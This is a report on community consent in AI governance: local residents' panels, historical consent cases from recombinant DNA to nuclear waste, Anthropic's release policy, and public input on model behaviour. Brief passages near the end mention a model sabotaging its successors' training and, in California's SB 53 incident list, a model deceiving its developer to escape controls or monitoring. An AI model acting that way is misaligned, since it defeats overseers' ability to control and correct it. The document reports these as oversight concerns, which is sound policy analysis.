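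Members talk mostly in small groups with a facilitator, who should draw out quiet members and keep their own opinions to themselves. Beckett and Fryer-Smith found that the Liverpool facilitators varied widely in skill, and they advised the organizers to rearrange the groups halfway through, partly because one group had become uncomfortable. Several members resisted, but most later said the change had helped. In Snohomish County, members acted out scenes, such as a caller reporting a heart attack to an obtuse AI phone operator. Hillary Moralez, who called herself something of a Luddite, said she had found common ground with members who favored AI, starting with a shared dislike of AI phone calls.

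### Writing the recommendations

Whoever condenses a panel's suggestions into a short list gains influence. The Liverpool members wrote about 80 draft principles. The chair grouped and cut them to 40 and then to 22, mostly over lunch on the last day, and members ranked the remaining 22. Some did not understand how the list had shrunk, and members at one table were frustrated after spending a long time on their wording. The organisers cut the top 12 to 11 after talking to members and to the organisations that would have to follow the principles. Only one of the 31 members who answered the final survey disliked the result, so the editing probably did little harm. Panels can avoid doubts about the editing by voting earlier and letting members merge their own drafts.

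The one dissatisfied member thought nobody could enforce a charter without specific targets. A Snohomish County group proposed a specific target, under which the county would stop using any AI system that an audit found to be wrong more than 15% of the time. Others wanted 5%. A single limit for every system is crude, since a 5% error rate may be tolerable in software that sorts mail but dangerous in the tool that suggests questions to the county's 911 operators. But staff can check whether a system meets the limit, and they would have to explain themselves if they ignored it. The assembly approved 35 of more than 50 proposals.

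### What the hosts did next

A charter from the London borough of Camden has the longest record of anything these panels have produced. The table compares Camden's two panels with the others. Involve, a charity that specialises in public participation, designed the first Camden panel.

| Place | Who took part | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camden, 2021 and 2023 | 19 residents, then about 20 new ones, for three days each | The council's use of data | Charter of seven principles, later eight |
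| Greater Manchester, since 2023 | Residents recruited through outreach | AI ideas that companies, researchers and the council present | Comments on each idea |
| Liverpool City Region, 2025 | 59 residents, four days | Trustworthy and beneficial data and AI | Charter of 11 principles |
| Snohomish County, 2026 | 29 residents, three weekends | The county's use of AI | 35 recommendations |
| Cambridge, 2026 | 40 residents | Surveillance technology | First meeting set for October 24 |

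Camden's council adopted its Data Charter in January 2022. It promised to publish its data protection assessments and hold a yearly residents' panel, according to Cities Today. The assessments are on a public website, but after the 2023 panel the council replaced the panels with informal events called Camden Talks, as it announced in *Camden updates Data Charter* (2023). The latest event, in July 2025, drew about 15 people.

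Camden Council's *Our commitments to the Data Charter* promises a residents' panel before the council decides to adopt any technology it does not already use. The council has since begun trials of ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and other tools, with 100 to 200 people in each six-month cycle. Its page *Camden's Generative AI Pilot Programme* lists 75 possible uses, including finding themes in residents' replies to public consultations. Neither that page nor *The Council's approach to the future use of Artificial Intelligence technology* (2026), a report to councillors, mentions a residents' panel on these tools. The council could argue that a trial is not yet a decision to adopt, but early use would make it harder to refuse the tools later, as with the TrapWire trial in Pflugerville.

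In Liverpool, all three conveners signed letters of support, and the combined authority said it would build the principles into its rules for handling information. At the launch in July 2025, a regional cabinet member said this work had already begun, according to the Civic Data Cooperative's *Launching LCR Data and AI Charter*. Nobody enforces the signatories' commitments. The cooperative, which ran the panel, wrote a guide with questions for each new project about who will benefit and how anyone will know. The cooperative's funding was due to end in December 2025, and the university now lists it as a completed project.

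Civic Data Cooperative's *Liverpool City Region Residents' Assembly on Data and AI Innovation* (2025) states that the assembly's charter gives innovators an "actionable social license". But the assembly has ended, and its 59 members have no procedure for withdrawing that consent. In DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance*, Chwalisz asks whether panels run by AI companies can provide real oversight or are only a way for the companies to seek legitimacy. The same question applies to public bodies that convene panels on their own plans.

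When members of Snohomish County's civic assembly saw the list of AI tools the county already used, including Copilot and Flock's license plate readers, one asked, "Why are we here?" The county council received the assembly's 35 recommendations in July, and council members said they would consider writing them into law. Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government* notes that the decision is the council's alone.

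A host can guard against this suspicion by convening the panel before it signs a contract and stating in advance how it will respond if the panel says no. Cambridge came fairly close to doing this. Its council voted in May 2026 to end its contract for ShotSpotter, which listens for gunshots, then temporarily switched the system back on in August after a fatal shooting. The assembly will therefore advise on a question the council has already decided both ways, and either answer is plausible.

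To keep its host from ignoring its advice, a panel needs the host to promise a reply by a set date. Culver City, California, committed to a specific council meeting at which it would answer 42 recommendations from its panel on the city budget, according to the city's *Culver City Receives Report on First Civic Assembly*. Vilnius, Lithuania, is publishing two progress reports in 2026 on its first assembly, according to DemocracyNext's *Notes from Vilnius’ first citizens’ assembly* (2026). Ostbelgien's rules are stricter because its parliament must give reasons for rejecting any recommendation. A duty to reply does not force a council to agree, but it gives residents and reporters something to quote if the council does nothing.

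### One-off and standing panels

One-off panels are slow. Liverpool's organisers began work in September 2024 and launched the charter ten months later. Snohomish County's council received its panel's recommendations about a year after voting. Cambridge was quicker, planning its first meeting for less than three months after the council's order. A panel set up to judge one chatbot could easily report after the developer had replaced the model.

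A standing panel already has its members and budget. It can ask a year later what happened to its advice, which the Liverpool members cannot do as a group. It can also deal with several small decisions in one sitting. Pflugerville's TrapWire deal, at about $13,000 a year, would cost less than half of what a town would spend to select new members by lottery and pay them.

Under Manchester Metropolitan University's *Greater Manchester People’s Panel for AI Terms of Reference* (2023), companies and researchers pitch ideas to the panel, which responds. Recent sessions have covered services that Manchester City Council is considering. In 2024 the organisers recruited through five free roadshows, rather than a lottery, in areas where many people lack internet access or digital skills. More than half of the 40 or so residents who came were interested in joining, according to the Local Government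 Association's *Manchester City Council*. This approach reaches people whom Liverpool's letters missed, but it does not ensure that the panel is representative of the city.

The panel hears ideas early, when they are easy to change, but the people who want to sell or build something decide which ideas to bring. The council has praised the sessions for challenging its assumptions, and the Local Government Association said the council's teams were still working out how to build the lessons into their policies.

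Standing members may also grow close to the officials they advise, or become specialists who no longer think like their neighbors. Ostbelgien limits both risks by replacing its council members after 18 months and drawing new people for each panel. Camden's experience suggests that a yearly panel based only on a council's promise can disappear when the council changes its mind, so a standing panel is safer if an ordinance creates it.

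### Local AI councils

Mushkani and colleagues propose that towns make bodies of this kind permanent and eventually give them power. They rework Arnstein's ladder into four tiers. In the lowest, people are only consumers of AI who can fill in a survey. In the second, companies take some feedback, in the third, governments set the rules, and in the fourth, citizens have control. Communities would move up by gaining institutions such as legally required audits, a council with a partial say over deployments, and trusts that own data on residents' behalf.

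The local AI council is an early step. Cities, civic groups and companies would set it up to give advice, and over time it might gain the authority to make binding decisions. None of the five panels above has a route to that authority. Also unlike the panels, the council would consider the aims of AI systems, the data they use and the risks a community will accept year after year.

The critics the paper cites raise the usual objections about expertise and inconsistent rules, and fear that local bodies would favor local prejudices. Mushkani and colleagues answer that higher levels of government would still set broad standards, and that in fields such as medicine and aviation, specialists would handle the technical limits while residents set the goals. This answer applies better to AI that a town buys than to the release of a model.

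Their evidence comes from nine participatory projects. In one, donors, volunteers and charities designed a program that matches food donations to organisations. In tests on past records, the program sent more food to poor areas than human staff had. The project shows that ordinary participants can make good choices about a system's goals. None of the nine projects is a municipal council with authority over purchases, so they cannot show how such a body would use its power.

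The proposal also has practical gaps. Mushkani and colleagues leave funding to later research and set no test for when a council has earned more authority. Including companies as founding partners would bring back the problem of hosts writing the question. A town could start more modestly by requiring a two-thirds vote of its elected council to buy a high-risk system over the AI council's objection. Elected members would still make the final decision, but overriding the advice would be harder.

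Atlanta has taken a step in this direction. A city commission on AI, chaired by a council member, spent a year on a report that recommended a permanent AI Advisory Board. The board's first meeting was due in the last quarter of 2026, according to WSB-TV's *Atlanta commission finishes report on AI, recommends city use it, with caveats*. The report also recommended that the city use AI, so it took a position before the board met on whether to use AI at all, which a panel of residents might have wanted to ask first.

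## Community consent for other risky technologies

Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked nine residents whether a new kind of genetic research was safe enough to allow in the city, fifty years before it drew 40 residents by lot to advise it on surveillance technology. Other communities have since faced similar questions about genetically modified mosquitoes and nuclear waste, and enough time has passed to see the results of their answers.

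### Cambridge and recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA research joins DNA from different organisms, usually inside bacteria that then multiply. In the early 1970s, biologists began to worry that such bacteria might escape and cause disease. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the research, issued safety guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines ranked laboratories from P1 to P4 by how well they contained organisms, and required some experiments to use weakened bacteria that rarely survive outside a laboratory.

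Harvard planned a P3 laboratory. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) reports that the university had announced a public meeting that February in a newspaper's classified section, in a notice that did not mention recombinant DNA. Few people came. Most residents heard of the plan in June from the cover of the *Boston Phoenix*, and Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who had quarrelled with Harvard for years, called hearings. On July 7 the council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments only, as *Current Opinion* then reported. Its publisher was Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists that had helped to raise the alarm. The council later extended the moratorium by three months and then by 30 days.

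City Manager James Sullivan explained his choice of review board in a letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976). He rejected a board of supporters, opponents and neutral residents because he thought the first two groups would spend their time trying to win over the neutral residents. He rejected a board of scientists because he doubted he could find any without fixed views. He chose residents "from different walks of life", including a nurse, a structural engineer, an infectious disease doctor, a nun and a former mayor. The board was less neutral than he suggested, since one member, Sheldon Krimsky of Tufts University, was aligned with Science for the People. The city's health commissioner, who was to chair the board, gave up his vote because of a possible conflict of interest.

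Sullivan allowed the board to hire scientific consultants, with his approval, and to request reports from the universities' own safety committees. The board had two months to report, according to Cramer's *Sullivan Names Nine Residents To Sit On DNA Review Panel*, but took five. *Dealing With Experts* (Park and Thacher, 1977) describes meetings every two weeks, some of them closed, with witnesses ranging from NIH officials to laboratory technicians. The members heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*.

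In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended letting the research proceed under stricter conditions than the NIH's. Dalton reported in *DNA, Eventually* that prominent biologists on both sides praised the board's work. One of them, Matthew Meselson, had only one reservation, which was that the board wanted weakened bacteria in every P3 experiment. He believed that none of the other 12 NIH-funded sites required this.

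The Cambridge City Council passed rules for recombinant DNA research 9–0 on February 7, 1977. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made the NIH guidelines binding on everyone in the city, whereas the NIH could bind only the scientists it funded. It also banned the experiments that needed the strictest containment, required laboratories to monitor their workers' health, and put a resident from outside the institution on each university's safety committee. The city could fine a laboratory $200 a day for breaking the rules, and the health commissioner could close it.

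Enforcement started badly. Templeton's *Cambridge Councilor Criticizes DNA Monitoring Committee* reports that the new city committee meant to oversee the research had not met by September, although MIT had been doing experiments since the spring. In 1978 the council accidentally repealed the rules while passing another ordinance. The mistake was discovered in 1980, when Biogen, a biotechnology company, asked to open a laboratory.

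Biogen wanted Cambridge to restore its rules on recombinant DNA. It agreed to inspections, health monitoring and fees, but objected to a yearly public review of its permit, which might end a project after the company had spent millions. The council's 1981 ordinance provided for an annual inspection instead, and made companies pay for the city's enforcement staff, as The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA* reported. Under the later version in the City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Technology* (2022), permits last a year, but the city can revoke one or refuse to renew it only if the holder has materially broken the rules. The commissioner can also close a laboratory at once if a violation poses an immediate and severe threat, but the city cannot use either power just because residents have changed their minds.

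Scheffler argues that the rules helped the industry because companies could predict them. The Genetics Institute, another early company, first tried Somerville, a neighboring city with no rules. 200 residents turned out, and the aldermen seemed ready to ban the research. The company met protests in Boston too, and settled in Cambridge in 1982. By 2024, ninety communities in the area had their own rules. The rules did not drive the industry away, but they probably mattered less than the universities, since Biogen's internal papers called being close to MIT or Harvard essential.

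Some scientists did go elsewhere for particular experiments. Walter Gilbert, a Harvard chemist and a founder of Biogen, feared delay and did important gene-cloning work at Porton Down, a British biological warfare laboratory.

Park and Thacher thought the board had shown that lay people could judge experts, but complained that it had looked only at immediate health risks and not at who would profit from the research or what else it might be used for. The board admitted this limit, and also wrote that knowledge could not justify risks to the public "unless an informed citizenry is willing to accept those risks". George Church, a geneticist who worked in Gilbert's laboratory, later said that the debate had been almost entirely about accidents and had ignored deliberate misuse.

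### Mosquitoes in the Florida Keys

The Florida Keys Mosquito Control District asked voters directly about releasing genetically modified mosquitoes and got two different answers. The district, which has five elected commissioners, began planning a trial with Oxitec, a British company, after an outbreak of dengue fever in Key West in 2009 and 2010. Oxitec would release male *Aedes aegypti* mosquitoes, the species that spreads dengue and Zika. The males do not bite, but they pass on a gene that kills their offspring before adulthood. Ernst, Haenchen and colleagues (2015) reported in *Awareness and Support of Release of Genetically Modified “Sterile” Mosquitoes* that only half the residents of Key West had heard of the idea, although officials had publicised it, and only half of those supported it.

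Oxitec picked Key Haven, a community of about 1,000 people, because seawater and a highway isolate its mosquitoes, KFF Health News reported. In November 2016 the district put one advisory question to Key Haven and another to the whole of Monroe County:

| Voters | For the trial | Against | Share for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key Haven | 224 | 419 | 35% |
| Monroe County | 23,218 | 16,912 | 58% |

These counts come from Florida Politics' *Key Haven residents vote against mosquito test*. Most commissioners had said they would follow the public vote, according to Scientific American, but had not said which vote they meant. Voters also had a more direct influence, because three of the board's five seats were on the same ballot, as WLRN (2016) reported. Key Haven's refusal held, although it was not binding. The board approved a contract with Oxitec by 3–2, and its chairman, Phil Goodman, said it would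 look for another site, according to Gov1's *Florida Voters Move GMO Mosquitoes Trial, Zika Solve Forward*.

The residents of the new sites never got a separate vote. Four commissioners opposed another referendum, and the board's lawyer, Dirk Smits, advised that it could only be another straw vote. "You can’t do a binding giveaway of your power," he said, according to Keys Weekly's *Mosquito District workshop focuses on Keys trials*. The board could cite the 2016 vote, in which 31 of 33 precincts backed a trial somewhere in the county, but most voters found that easy to support because they expected the mosquitoes to go to Key Haven.

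After the 2016 vote, Oxitec also replaced the mosquito strain that regulators had reviewed, OX513A, with OX5034, whose male offspring survive and carry the gene for several generations. The US Environmental Protection Agency approved trials of the new strain in May 2020, after receiving 31,179 comments against it and 56 in favor. The Florida Keys Mosquito Control District (FKMCD) and Oxitec answered in *FKMCD Oxitec Fact Sheet Webinar 5* that public comment was "not a vote on the technology". That August the commissioners approved the trial 4–1, according to FKMCD's *FKMCD Board APPROVES Oxitec Mosquito Pilot Project in Florida Keys* (2020).

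In late April 2021, the FKMCD–Oxitec Mosquito Project set out toaster-sized boxes of eggs on private properties, Milius reported in *Science News*. The project ran for three seasons, and its *About Us* page states that no further releases took place.

*Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* summarises critics' main reasons for doubting that the process was fair. Three federal agencies claimed jurisdiction in turn, so opponents did not know whom to petition. The company and environmental groups both campaigned so hard that the votes may reflect their influence more than residents' own views. The district informed people but did not hold a real discussion with them. *Oxitec and MosquitoMate in the United States* likewise found a gap between what the public expected of the process and how it worked. Outsiders also signed a petition against the trial, which had 165,000 signatures, about four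 times the number of votes cast in the whole county.

### Burying nuclear waste

Sweden went further than Florida and wrote local consent into law. Spent nuclear fuel stays dangerous for more than 100,000 years, and several countries plan to bury it hundreds of meters down. SKB, which Sweden's nuclear power companies own, met protests when it drilled test holes in the 1980s. In 1992 it asked municipalities to volunteer. Residents of Storuman and Malå, in the north, voted no in local referendums in 1995 and 1997, and SKB left both. It then focused on places with or near nuclear plants, and in 2009 it chose Forsmark, in the municipality of Östhammar.

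The Swedish government normally cannot license a nuclear waste repository unless the municipal council agrees. It can override a refusal if the project is of exceptional national importance, but only if no municipality with a suitable site would accept it. Finland's law also requires the council's consent but has no such exception. The council of Eurajoki, Finland, voted 20–7 in 2000 to accept a repository.

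Nuclear power companies pay into a Swedish national fund, which gave the municipality of Östhammar money to hire its own experts and inform its residents. The fund also supported environmental groups for some years. In January 2018, a court reviewing the plan for a nuclear fuel repository in Östhammar raised doubts about whether the copper canisters for the fuel would resist corrosion, and the municipality cancelled a referendum planned for that March. The council approved the repository 38–7 in October 2020, the government approved it in January 2022, and construction began in 2025.

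Canada's search for a nuclear waste site relied on a promise rather than a legal veto. The Nuclear Waste Management Organization, set up by the companies that produce the waste, promised to build only where it had willing hosts. It invited communities to come forward in 2010, and 22 did. By 2024 two areas in Ontario remained. In South Bruce, a farming municipality, 51% of voters said yes. In Ignace, a former mining town of about 1,200 people in the northwest, about 77% of poll participants were in favor, and the council agreed. Members of Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation, whose territory includes the site near Ignace, voted in November 2024 to proceed to the next stage. The organization chose the Ignace area ten days later.

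Wabigoon Lake said its vote did not approve the repository. The Nation agreed to detailed technical and environmental studies and will assess the project under its own process as well as the federal one.

### What made consent meaningful

| | Cambridge | Florida Keys | Östhammar | Ignace and Wabigoon Lake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gave an answer | Nine lay residents, then the council | Voters in Key Haven and the county | The municipal council | Ignace's residents and council; members of the Nation |
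| Did it bind anyone? | The board's advice did not; the ordinance did | No | Yes, with a narrow exception | Only through the organisation's promise |
| Who paid for independent advice? | The city; later, permit holders | No fund for residents on record; the district and Oxitec supplied information | A national fund that nuclear companies pay into | The waste organisation |
| Could the community withdraw? | Only if a laboratory broke the rules | Only by electing a different board | Until the government's decision | Ignace until it agreed; the Nation still has decisions to make |
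| Time taken | 7 months | About 12 years, from first plans to release | 28 years, from SKB's invitation to the vote | 14 years |
| Result | Research under stricter rules | No trial in Key Haven; releases on other islands | Repository under construction | Site chosen, approvals still needed |

Communities did not need a legal veto to turn a project away when the developer had other sites. Key Haven, Storuman and Malå all refused in advisory votes, and each time the developer went elsewhere, which delayed the project but did not end it. A community asked after a developer has run out of other sites is in a much weaker position, even with a veto, because it will face more pressure to say yes. Sweden's exception to the veto covers that situation.

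Independent advice made a difference in Cambridge, where the board could question both sides and impose a condition that Harvard's scientists had not asked for. A community can take industry money and still get independent advice if someone else controls the money, as in Sweden. Canada's arrangement is weaker because the organisation seeking consent also paid for much of the help.

Consent also has to cover what happens after approval. Cambridge set clear conditions and could close laboratories, but for months nobody checked whether the laboratories were complying. Wabigoon Lake kept the right to make later decisions, so it can respond to what the studies find. Voters in the Florida Keys did not get another vote when the mosquito strain and the release sites changed.

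Payments to hosts are harder to judge. Ignace's agreement is worth about C$170 million over roughly 80 years, or about C$1,800 a year per resident. Supporters see this as fair compensation for a service to the whole country. Critics reply that a shrinking town with few other prospects is not free to refuse, and that the waste organisation had been paying for local projects in Ignace for years before the poll. Sweden reduced this pressure with an unusual agreement. SKB promised the two finalist municipalities up to 2 billion kronor between them, with three-quarters going to the one it did not choose, because the winner would gain the jobs. The payments were therefore hardly a reason to want the repository. Even so, Östhammar already depended on a nuclear plant, so its residents were more used to the industry than most Swedes.

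Neighboring communities have the strongest case that they were left out. The Canadian site is about 40 kilometers from Ignace and outside the town's boundaries. Eagle Lake First Nation, which says the site is on its territory too, went to court because the organisation had not treated it as a host. Grassy Narrows First Nation, which is downstream, also objects, and towns on the route from the reactors in southern Ontario had no vote on the trucks. But a wider vote would not necessarily protect the people closest to the risk. In the Keys, the county would have outvoted Key Haven, whose residents cast fewer than 2% of the ballots. Requiring separate agreement from the nearest community and from others with a claim to the land, as Canada's process did in part, protects both better than one combined vote.

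### What carries over to AI

In most of these cases, a refusal protected the people who refused. *Aedes aegypti* rarely flies more than a few hundred meters, and a repository can leak only at its own site. Refusing the release of an AI model doesn't protect a town in this way, because a model released elsewhere still reaches it.

When fear of recombinant DNA was at its height, the technology seemed more like a released AI model, because its harms could spread far beyond one city. When a reporter asked about the safety of Cambridge's residents, the chairman of Harvard's biohazards committee replied that if an organism escaped, "we might as well be talking about the world". He meant to calm people, but he was right about the limits of a local rule. If the research had produced a bacterium able to cause a pandemic, a ban in Cambridge would have left residents exposed to the same work at a dozen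 other NIH-funded sites. The city could deal with local hazards, such as waste in old sewers, rats in laboratories and infected workers. A city council that wants to prevent the worst outcomes of AI has the same problem Cambridge had with a pandemic, because a local ban would not stop the work elsewhere.

The option to withdraw consent also does not transfer well to AI. The mosquito project could stop releasing eggs, and Oxitec's gene would then die out. Scientists are also working on gene drives, which make a modified gene spread through a wild population by itself, possibly across borders. *Informed consent in field trials of gene-drive mosquitoes* notes that a US National Academies report on gene drives did not explicitly address whether people near a trial must give informed consent. An AI model that anyone can download is more like a gene drive than Oxitec's mosquito, because the people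 where it is first released cannot consent for everyone it will reach, and nobody can recall it.

AI systems tied to a place resemble the older cases much more closely. Examples include driverless cars, data centers, police drones over a neighborhood, hospital robots that give out medicine, and a trial of an AI tutor in one school district. A refusal keeps the system away from the people who refuse it, the operator can usually go elsewhere, and the community can inspect what it has allowed. Under the existing ordinance, a company that let an AI model plan and run recombinant DNA experiments in an automated laboratory in Cambridge would need a city permit, because the rules apply to anyone who uses the technique, regardless of who or what designs the experiments.

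A school district could copy several features of these cases for an AI tutor. It could ask parents at the trial schools for consent separately from the rest of the district, use a fee from the vendor to hire its own evaluator, and agree to only one term at a time. The mosquito trial suggests also requiring a new decision when the vendor replaces the model. AI models change far more often than mosquito strains, so the district would need to say in advance which changes require a new decision, such as letting the tutor grade pupils or contact them at home.

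## Community input into a developer's release decision

A school district can insist on deciding again whether to use an AI tutor when the vendor replaces its model, but it has no vote on whether the developer releases that model. Developers have involved some outsiders through public votes on how a model should behave, early access for selected organisations and expert reviews of risk. How much this input affects a release depends on the steps a developer follows, and Anthropic has published the steps it uses.

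### How Anthropic decides on a release

Anthropic published the first company framework for catastrophic AI risk in September 2023. Since then, 11 other companies have adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8 is voluntary and covers only the most severe harms.

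Anthropic begins by testing a model against four capability thresholds. The first covers models that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a known chemical or biological weapon. The second covers models that could replace the few hundred specialists able to design a new one. The third covers models with enough access and independence to sabotage important work, including the training of their own successors. The fourth concerns AI research, and Anthropic will treat it as crossed if its models could do the work of all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the pace of progress.

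A model that crosses a threshold can still be released, but it needs stronger safeguards. Safeguards against weapons misuse include software filters that block dangerous requests, exemptions for trusted users, and payments to outsiders who find ways around the filters. Staff then describe the threats, test results and safeguards in a Risk Report and explain why the benefits justify the remaining risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to deploy the model.

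They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The board and the trust must also approve the release if the case for it relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks.

Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, not with every model. It publishes a separate analysis when a new model is significantly more capable than those already analysed, so it can release a smaller upgrade under an older assessment.

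| Step | Outsiders with a role now | What a community body could add |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the thresholds | The trust, which the board consults | Which harms residents would refuse to risk |
| Testing | Expert testers and people who hunt for flaws | Test cases from local clinics, schools and emergency lines |
| Weighing risk against benefit | Trusted experts, and outside reviewers in some cases | Whether residents value the claimed benefits |
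| Staged access | Organisations that Anthropic selects | Which public services should come early |
| Monitoring after release | Researchers and people who report incidents | Reports of harm from places where people use the model |

The right-hand column is hypothetical, since the policy's governance rules give no role to towns, residents or users. The outside reviewers must be experts on dangerous capabilities and have no financial ties to Anthropic, and the trust must approve them. Anthropic doesn't have to use them unless a model has crossed the threshold for AI research and the public version of the report omits information that a safety researcher would need. The reviewers have 30 days to comment, and Anthropic may finish its own review before they do.

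Expertise helps least in weighing a model's risks against its benefits. A specialist can estimate how much a model would help someone build a weapon, but can't determine whether faster software development is worth that risk to people who will never use the software.

A community that got a promise into such a policy could lose it quickly. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. Earlier versions committed the company to keep the risks from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. Since February, Anthropic has separated the safeguards it will apply on its own from those it recommends for the industry, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. GovAI preferred honesty about this to a promise the company would not keep, but feared that others would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

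### Public votes on a model's behavior

Developers have consulted the public far more about what a model should say than about whether to release it. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked Americans to help write a constitution, the written principles that Anthropic trains its models to follow. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the process.

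The researchers recruited 1,002 adults who matched the country on age, gender, income and region. They screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI, a group that Liverpool's organisers had tried to recruit. Participants used Polis, an online tool in which people vote on short statements and add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers kept 275 statements after removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that could not be met through a constitution, such as "The AI should report illegal activity".

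To choose among these, Polis's method sorted participants into two groups that tended to vote alike, and gave each statement a score:

score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

A statement supported by 90% of one group and 80% of the other would score 0.72, just below the cutoff of 0.723. A statement with 95% support in the larger group and 40% in the smaller would score only 0.38, even though about three-quarters of all participants would agree with it. The researchers chose the cutoff so that the public constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, as many as Anthropic's own.

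*Alignment as Jurisprudence* calls the experiment promising but objects that it is a kind of majority rule. The scoring partly addresses this objection by requiring support from both groups, but it protects only groups large enough for the software to separate. The software would place a tribe or a small town with an unusual view inside one of the two groups, where its view would be lost. A sample of 1,002 Americans also has only about a one-in-five chance of including anyone from a given town of 80,000.

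Anthropic trained one model on the public's constitution and another on its own. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on a test of nine social dimensions, and did equally well on language, mathematics and helpfulness. On contentious topics it tended to recast the question in positive terms where the other model refused. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its principles. According to *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025), only one clause from the public's list went into a model that Anthropic released.

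In August 2025, OpenAI compared public views with its Model Spec, a long document that sets out how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people disagree. They ranked four possible answers to each prompt and explained their choices, without being asked to read the Spec. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that participants agreed about 80% of the time with an AI model that ranked the same answers according to the Spec. This figure measures agreement with one model's reading of the Spec rather than with the Spec itself.

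The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual content and criticism of conspiracy theories. An AI model and human researchers used them to draft changes to the Spec, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to accept. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news summary, the company clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience. It refused to allow more political content tailored to individuals, which many participants wanted, because it could enable large-scale manipulation. It also put off allowing erotica for consenting adults.

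OpenAI's refusal on political content was defensible, since participants had judged single answers and not the effect of giving them to millions of people. OpenAI acknowledged this limit, and that it had not shown participants the final changes to check that it had understood their views. Participants therefore influenced the details of the rules but could not require the company to adopt a particular result.

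In March 2026 OpenAI wrote in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it was still investing in this kind of public feedback. In June Anthropic published a survey of 51,993 Americans, which YouGov had carried out in November and December 2025. Only 15% trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, compared with 19% for state and local government and 43% for independent experts (Anthropic, 2026).

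The survey aimed for about 1,000 people in most states, so it can show how Indiana differs from Texas. A city the size of Bloomington would account for about a dozen of Indiana's respondents, too few to show what its residents think. Respondents also had no decision to make. Anthropic cites the results alongside its policy proposals, which include government power to block or recall dangerous AI.

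### Who received Claude Mythos Preview

Early access to a model can matter more to a town than a vote on how the model behaves. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including every major operating system. It gave selected organisations access to the model, but did not release it to the public, so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools.

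Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 12 launch partners, including Anthropic. They are technology and security companies, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Over 40 more organisations that build or maintain critical software received access, but Anthropic did not name them. No local government, hospital or water utility was among the 12, although Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026) pointed out that water and energy systems are among hackers' biggest targets.

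The unnamed group with access to Anthropic's Mythos model included the National Security Agency, according to a source cited in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). CISA, the federal agency that helps protect civilian infrastructure, did not have the model two weeks after the launch, according to another Axios report, *Scoop* (2026). Anthropic had briefed CISA on what Mythos could do. Both declined to comment on CISA's lack of access.

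On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, this time including some in power, water and healthcare. According to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company consulted existing partners, the security industry and the US government about the expansion, and each new partner had to meet its security requirements. It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, so the water and healthcare members were probably software suppliers or very large operators rather than a single town's waterworks or hospital.

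Giving suppliers access to the model first makes sense because one repair can protect every customer. But a town benefits only if it installs the repair. After the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, Anthropic reported that checking, disclosing and patching them had become the bottleneck. A utility with one part-time technician needs help installing repairs more than it needs the model.

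Anthropic set up a separate program that offers state, local, tribal and territorial governments up to $15 million in credits for its AI services. Smaller governments can apply for up to $100,000 each, and participants also receive training and weekly support. They use the company's publicly available models, not Mythos, according to StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program for state, local, tribal and territorial*. At $100,000 each, the full sum would cover 150 small governments, out of tens of thousands in the United States. Project Glasswing offered its partners up to $100 million in credits.

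The state officials quoted in StateScoop welcomed the program. Vitaliy Panych, California's chief information security officer, said governments would get the right tools to stay ahead of threats by working with developers. California and Texas were already taking part, so their officials' praise is little evidence of how people in towns without a place in the program feel about it.

Since October 6, security teams have been able to apply for one of three levels of access to Anthropic's strongest models, including Claude Mythos 5.1. A city's own team could apply, but the launch partners began six months earlier, and Anthropic still decides who qualifies.

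The US government has more power over access to AI models than any town does. Anthropic noted that it once issued an export control directive to suspend all access to two later models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

### Reporting an incident in California

Once a model is in use, California lets the public report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). SB 53, which also bars cities from making their own rules on catastrophic risk, required the office to accept these reports from anyone. Residents and developers can now file them confidentially through a portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

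The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill shortly before it passed, lists four kinds of incident:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, or alters or steals them, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk, as the act defines it, leads to actual harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
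- A model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

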